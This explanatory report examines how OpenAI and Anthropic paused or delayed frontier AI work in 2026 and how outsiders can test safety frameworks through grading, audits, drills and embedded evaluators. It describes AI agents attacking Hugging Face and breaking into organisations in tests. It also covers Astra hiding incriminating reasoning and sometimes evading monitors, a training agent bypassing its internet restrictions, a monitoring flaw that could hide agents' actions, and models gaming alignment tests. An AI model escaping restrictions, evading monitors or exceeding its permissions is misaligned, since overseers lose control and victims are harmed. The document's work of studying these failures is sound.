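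On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week training pause. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company paused this training after the Hugging Face breach to make its systems more secure, though Axios noted that the company told reporters its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. The pause did not result from the Astra finding, so it is weak evidence that a capability threshold can stop training. The finding did bring the strictest security rules into force for all work with the model, and on 18 August a significant number of projects were still paused until they could meet those rules.

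On 28 August OpenAI restarted its largest run, which was for future versions of Astra. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning.

OpenAI had improved Astra's own refusals. In tests that used jailbreaks to seek help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of getting past the refusals at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore also relies on filters, account monitoring and limited access. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

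OpenAI warned that its safeguards might interrupt customers' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that let a model attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

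OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August, but the model it then released, Astra, was harder to monitor. The monitoring depends heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra controls this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

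### Whether OpenAI followed its rule

OpenAI stopped the work on Astra that failed to meet its new security requirements and continued the rest. This can be defended for the period before 1 September, because the requirement to halt applied only to a model that had reached the Critical level, and OpenAI knew only that it could not rule this out. When OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level, it still did not halt all work. By then it had restarted its largest training run and was two days from releasing the model.

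A better defence is that the framework let OpenAI resume once it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, the company set requirements for isolating Astra, restricting its network access and monitoring it. If these count as the missing standard for Critical models, OpenAI arguably followed the rule. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the framework had an appendix illustrating the High standard but no equivalent for Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI was still planning to revise the framework, and it mentioned no finished standard in either of its September announcements.

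OpenAI had expected to update the framework before a model reached the Critical level. It did not, so it had to work out the requirements when it already had the model. It still followed the purpose of the rule more closely than its wording. It announced the danger within a day, tightened security during development and withheld the most dangerous abilities from most users.

OpenAI's leaders judged whether the safeguards were sufficient, and the public had little outside judgement to go on before the release. OpenAI's announcements of 1 and 3 September mention external jailbreak testing but don't report any outside body's opinion on whether the safeguards were sufficient. METR's August investigation had not examined the company's fixes. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra could break into its hardest test network, but this finding appeared with results for a later model, GPT-6.2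 Astra, so it came well after the release. It also measured what the model could do, not whether the safeguards worked.

### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI soon found that its new controls were insufficient. On 20 September, 23 days after it restarted its largest run, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run did not stop automatically as it should have, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity if they could not dismiss the most severe kind of alert within 30 minutes.

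This time OpenAI had a written safety case for the training run, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. Monitoring did raise an alert, but the model had reached the internet, so the safety case no longer held. OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models and all use of them with tools. This is the closest of these examples to a planned halt, because the company stopped when its written argument for continuing failed.

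OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. The company abandoned the model that had escaped and now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Altman and Brockman later said the pause had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage.

During the pause, OpenAI also found problems that it had missed in August. After the Hugging Face incident, it had left some services connected to the internet for purposes such as keeping logs. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that AI agents OpenAI assigned to look for weaknesses found them in almost every one of these services. The company fixed them, but on 23 October METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

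During the same pause, on 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI had released the original Astra 25 days earlier.

### Anthropic's pause and delays

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. When OpenAI announced its two-week pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some training too.

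Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Pretraining researchers switched to safeguards and security. Each team could return to its old work only after meeting security criteria that Anthropic itself had set, rather than on a fixed date.

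According to Fortune (2026), the engineers had begun to move in April, before Anthropic disclosed any break-ins. The company also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a tool that stops a task when a model appears to be trying to escape. Safety experts welcomed the measures at both companies, though some told Fortune that more was needed.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, though no incident had prompted the delay. It used the time to move more people to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company promised to extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had also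 postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

Anthropic's new 14-day wait before a frontier model can help build later ones is much shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require, although the company may lengthen it. The company had gone public that month, and its shares rose by about 10 percent on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not treat a six-week delay as a disaster, but one day's trading can't show how they would react to an indefinite halt.

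### Costly stops on the companies' own terms

| Case | What set it off | What the company did | How long | Known cost | Written trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Warning about weapons advice | Delayed release for testing | Nearly a week | Slightly later launch | Yes |
| Anthropic's ASL-3, May 2025 | Could not rule out the weapons threshold | Added safeguards, no pause | Ongoing | Planned 5 to 10 percent of staff for security | Yes |
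| OpenAI and biology, 2025 | Models approached High | Strengthened safeguards and testing | Ongoing | Not published | Yes |
| Mythos, 2026 | Exceptional hacking ability | Gave access to selected organisations | About three months until a filtered version | Some lost sales | Apparently not |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | AI agents attacked another company | Paused some training and internet-connected research | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Delayed research, extra monitoring | No |
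| Astra, August 2026 | Could not rule out Critical | Paused work below the new security standard, limited release | 27 days from warning to release | Later launch, extra monitoring | Yes, followed in part |
| Anthropic's training pause, disclosed September 2026 | Unauthorised actions by its models | Paused some training, moved staff | Until teams met security criteria | Delayed product features | No |
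| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | Agent reached the internet | Stopped training, evaluation and tool use of its top models | 11 days | One abandoned model | A failed safety case |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November 2026 | No incident | Postponed the next model, added a 14-day wait | At least six weeks for the delay | Later next model | No |

On a favourable reading, this record shows that companies will stop even when it hurts them. OpenAI paused training twice, for a total of about 25 of the 72 days between its admission on 21 July and the restart on 1 October, without any agreement that its rivals would do the same. In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. In 2023, a sceptic could reasonably have predicted that no company would do any of this.

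A less favourable reading is that the companies stop briefly, usually after something has gone wrong, and decide for themselves when to start again. At the usual rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch index, even if a two-week pause stopped all of a company's progress, it would set the company back only about half a point, which is well within the uncertainty of the scores. A six-week delay would set it back about 1.6 points. In every case in the table, the company judged its own safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI's first judgement after Hugging Face lasted little more than three weeks.

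The second reading fits the pauses in training better. Written thresholds worked best when they required a company to add safeguards to a model it could still sell. The broadest pauses followed incidents, and Anthropic's delay was voluntary. Karnofsky's prediction that no frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a safety framework therefore mostly held in 2026. OpenAI did stop alone, but mainly for other reasons.

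In each of these cases, the company could build any safeguard it lacked within a few weeks or months. OpenAI could isolate its training systems, and Anthropic could filter requests about weapons. Security against the most capable states might take years, and nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. If a model needed either of these, the company would have to pause for far longer than 11 days or six weeks, with no date for resuming.

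## How outsiders can test whether the plans work

No frontier developer has yet had to stop development for years, so nobody has seen whether one would. The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is also little evidence that the plans work, because a bad plan and a good one look the same while models are too weak to do great harm.

Suppose a good plan would prevent 95 percent of catastrophes and a bad one 50 percent, and an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to have either. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that the company's models become dangerous enough to test the plan, a year without a catastrophe raises the outsider's confidence that the plan is good from 50 to 50.1 percent. Ten such years raise it to about 51 percent. If the models were certain to become that dangerous, one year without a catastrophe would raise it to 66 percent, but a company with a bad plan would have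 had a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe that year.

Outsiders therefore need evidence they can gather before a disaster. They can grade the written promises, audit whether companies keep them, rehearse the response, compare forecasts with results, and check old decisions against what people learned later.

### Grading the written frameworks

In a study published in December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0 percent on a criterion it did not mention and 100 percent for meeting the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". The criteria fall into four areas with equal weight:

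| Area | What it covers | Range of scores | Median | Best clauses combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding dangers and working out how they would cause harm | 7–32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Acceptable risk, and the thresholds based on it | 5–28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they keep working | 5–41% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object and who audits | 7–49% | 20% | 75% |

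Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. OpenAI scored 33 percent. A company that copied the best clause on each criterion from its peers would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could improve a lot without devising new measures.

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for previously unknown dangers. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

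A high score is only weak evidence that a plan works. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote, not what they did, and they note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without publishing the test results it had promised in its framework. A company could also score well for having a threshold even if that threshold was far too high. Rankings also depend on the method. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in this study, but another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI, the non-profit that produced the study, disclosed in it that it had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which placed third.

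Scores also go out of date. Anthropic's score of 34 percent is for its May 2025 policy, which contained a promise to pause that the company dropped nine months later.

Grading is most useful for spotting changes in wording. Google DeepMind's framework used to have a threshold for AI that substantially accelerated research compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024, "e.g. 2x". The next version refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number. An outsider who measured a doubling could have said that AI had reached the old threshold, but people could disagree about whether a doubling meets the new one.

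### Should a plan put numbers on the risk?

Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, had attacked the whole approach in October 2023 in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, posted under the name simeon_c. He argued that scaling policies lacked core parts of ordinary risk management, were misleadingly rosy, and allowed companies to oversell and underdeliver. He compared them unfavourably with ISO/IEC 31000, a general standard for managing risk. He suggested calling them "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead, and said that "catastrophic scaling" might be a better name than "responsible scaling" if a company can't rule out a 1 percent risk of extinction.

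In 2025, Campos and five co-authors proposed an alternative, and the scoring study used its criteria. A company would state its risk tolerance, for example less than a 1 percent chance per year of causing over $500 million in damage. It would then choose a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard for its safeguards, and explain why meeting that standard keeps the risk within the tolerance. If it couldn't meet the standard, it would pause.

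The reasoning might go like this, using invented numbers. A company accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model helps someone carry out a biological attack. It expects 20 serious attempts a year to get such help, and thinks that 1 in 100 people who got it would succeed. Without filters, the company would expect 0.2 attacks a year (20 × 0.01), so to stay within its limit, the filters may let through at most 0.5 percent of attempts (0.001 ÷ 0.2). Outsiders can dispute the estimated number of attempts or the success rate, and a red team can measure whether the filters let through more than 0.5 percent.

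Others reply that the science doesn't yet support such numbers. Ajeya Cotra of METR makes a version of this point about audits in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent, "to put it generously". Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on alignment tests may have learned to game them. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies make few claims that anyone could cleanly prove false.

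This is a strong reply for loss of control. Nobody could estimate the equivalent of the 20 attempts for a model that might try to escape, so the final figure would be mostly guesswork. The reply is much weaker for safeguards against misuse, which companies already measure. OpenAI, for instance, measured how often Astra refused jailbreak attempts but had not set a minimum rate in its framework, even though setting one in advance would have required no new science.

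### Auditing compliance and attacking the monitors

The simplest audit checks whether a company did what it said. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised an outside review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic ran its tests on time, but not that the tests would catch a dangerous model. But even a narrow audit can find serious problems. Anyone who had checked whether the bioweapon filters were on for every group of users could have found the gap that Anthropic missed for eleven months. When The Next Web wrote about the August risk report, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to demand an outside review.

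A more demanding method is to attack the company's monitoring and see whether anyone notices. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research then each sent a researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

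These exercises test detection directly, and they found weaknesses at both companies. Finding none would have been less informative, because a more capable model might find a weakness that a person missed in three weeks. The public also learned much less than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report. The evaluators published only a broad summary and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

### Rehearsing a halt

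An outside observer could test a company's response without waiting for real danger by triggering a false alert at a random hour and timing how long staff take to stop a training run. A company with only a 70 percent chance of responding properly in each drill would pass ten in a row less than 3 percent of the time, so a modest number of drills could expose a poor plan.

The rehearsals that companies are known to hold may be useful, but they don't show how quickly anyone can stop a model. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are planning for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access or even power and water. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios,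 and Anthropic declined to comment. Among the twelve companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues graded, NVIDIA stands out for promising regular safety drills to test its emergency plans.

OpenAI's September escape amounted to an unplanned drill, and staff took much longer to stop the run than the company's own rule allowed.

Drills can show how quickly a company can stop a training run and whether staff have the authority to stop it. But they can't test whether the company would accept a large loss, because everyone in a drill knows the run will soon restart.

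### Comparing forecasts with results

A safety margin is reliable only if the forecast of progress behind it is accurate. METR provided an unusually good check in November 2026, after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

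Many well-informed people had expected a smaller speedup. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7, which rose to 1.9 once METR included the company's unreleased models. Anthropic's employees overestimated in informal polls, guessing that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those guesses as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company equally.

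METR also thought Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. People relying on public reports would have been slower to see the danger growing.

Companies could make such checks routine by publishing a predicted range for each important test result before they train a model. If a company forecasts well, about nine in ten results should fall inside its 90 percent ranges. If five out of ten fell outside, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, because a good forecaster would do that badly in only about one of every 600 sets of ten forecasts (assuming the results are independent).

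### Checking decisions afterwards

Later evidence can show whether a company was right to go ahead. In May, METR criticized Anthropic's February reasoning about automated research. The November measurement then showed that progress since October 2025 had been much faster than before, so some of the acceleration may have begun by February. But METR still judged the risk from the July models to be low. In hindsight, Anthropic's February reasoning looks weak, but its decision to continue does not look clearly wrong.

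Anthropic's threshold for a doubling of the rate of progress is a better test, because it is specific enough for people to disagree about whether the company has crossed it. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra's view that it seems to have done so already. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If Anthropic disagrees with Cotra, it will have to explain why.

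Developers can also run new tests on old models. If a model turns out to have been above a threshold that the company said it was safely below, detection failed, even if nobody was hurt. Outsiders need a dated record of what the company knew and expected at the time to tell whether it was careless or unlucky.

### Embedded evaluators in practice

All of these checks work better with access to a company's internal evidence, which embedded evaluators are meant to have. Anthropic began giving a team from METR this access in October 2026, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information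 or the design of the models.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may criticise these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

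On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements giving METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and partly trained models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged in September.

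Apollo's assignment shows what a useful evaluation can look like. Six people will spend four months testing four claims, each of which could turn out to be false: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In a published report, Apollo may use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

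Employees also have to feel free to talk, because staff who fear dismissal will tell outside evaluators less. In October, OpenAI fired three people for violating its policies on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

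AI companies pay some evaluators but not others. METR runs on donations and accepts no fees, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business is another of its evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Unlike METR, Accenture has a financial reason to keep Anthropic happy. But METR can't get access without the companies' permission, so donations don't make it fully independent.

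METR is limited more by hiring than by money. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, says it has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

Anthropic has repeated Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison works against the company, because large banks are supervised by whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established process. He says six people cannot audit a frontier developer. METR also lacks a bank regulator's power to order changes, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

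Redactions may be the bigger problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful in its November study of acceleration, which was separate from the embedded programme. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but defends it by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable worry, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement, since METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer, but the redacted evidence still isn't public.

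### Observations that should change people's minds

Confidence in a company's plan should rise if:

- staff stop a frontier training run within the company's own time limit in ten unannounced drills, timed by an outsider
- at least eight of the next ten test results for new models fall inside 90 percent ranges that the company published before training
- embedded evaluators confirm in print that the company has fixed the flaws they found
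- the company withholds a model because it crossed a published threshold, and keeps withholding it after a rival releases an equally capable one

Confidence should fall if:

- a victim or journalist reveals an incident before the company's own monitoring catches it, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face
- the company loosens a threshold within six months of a model reaching it, without publishing evidence that the danger has fallen
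- new tests show that an old model had passed a threshold when the company said it had not
- an evaluator loses access within a year of publishing a critical report
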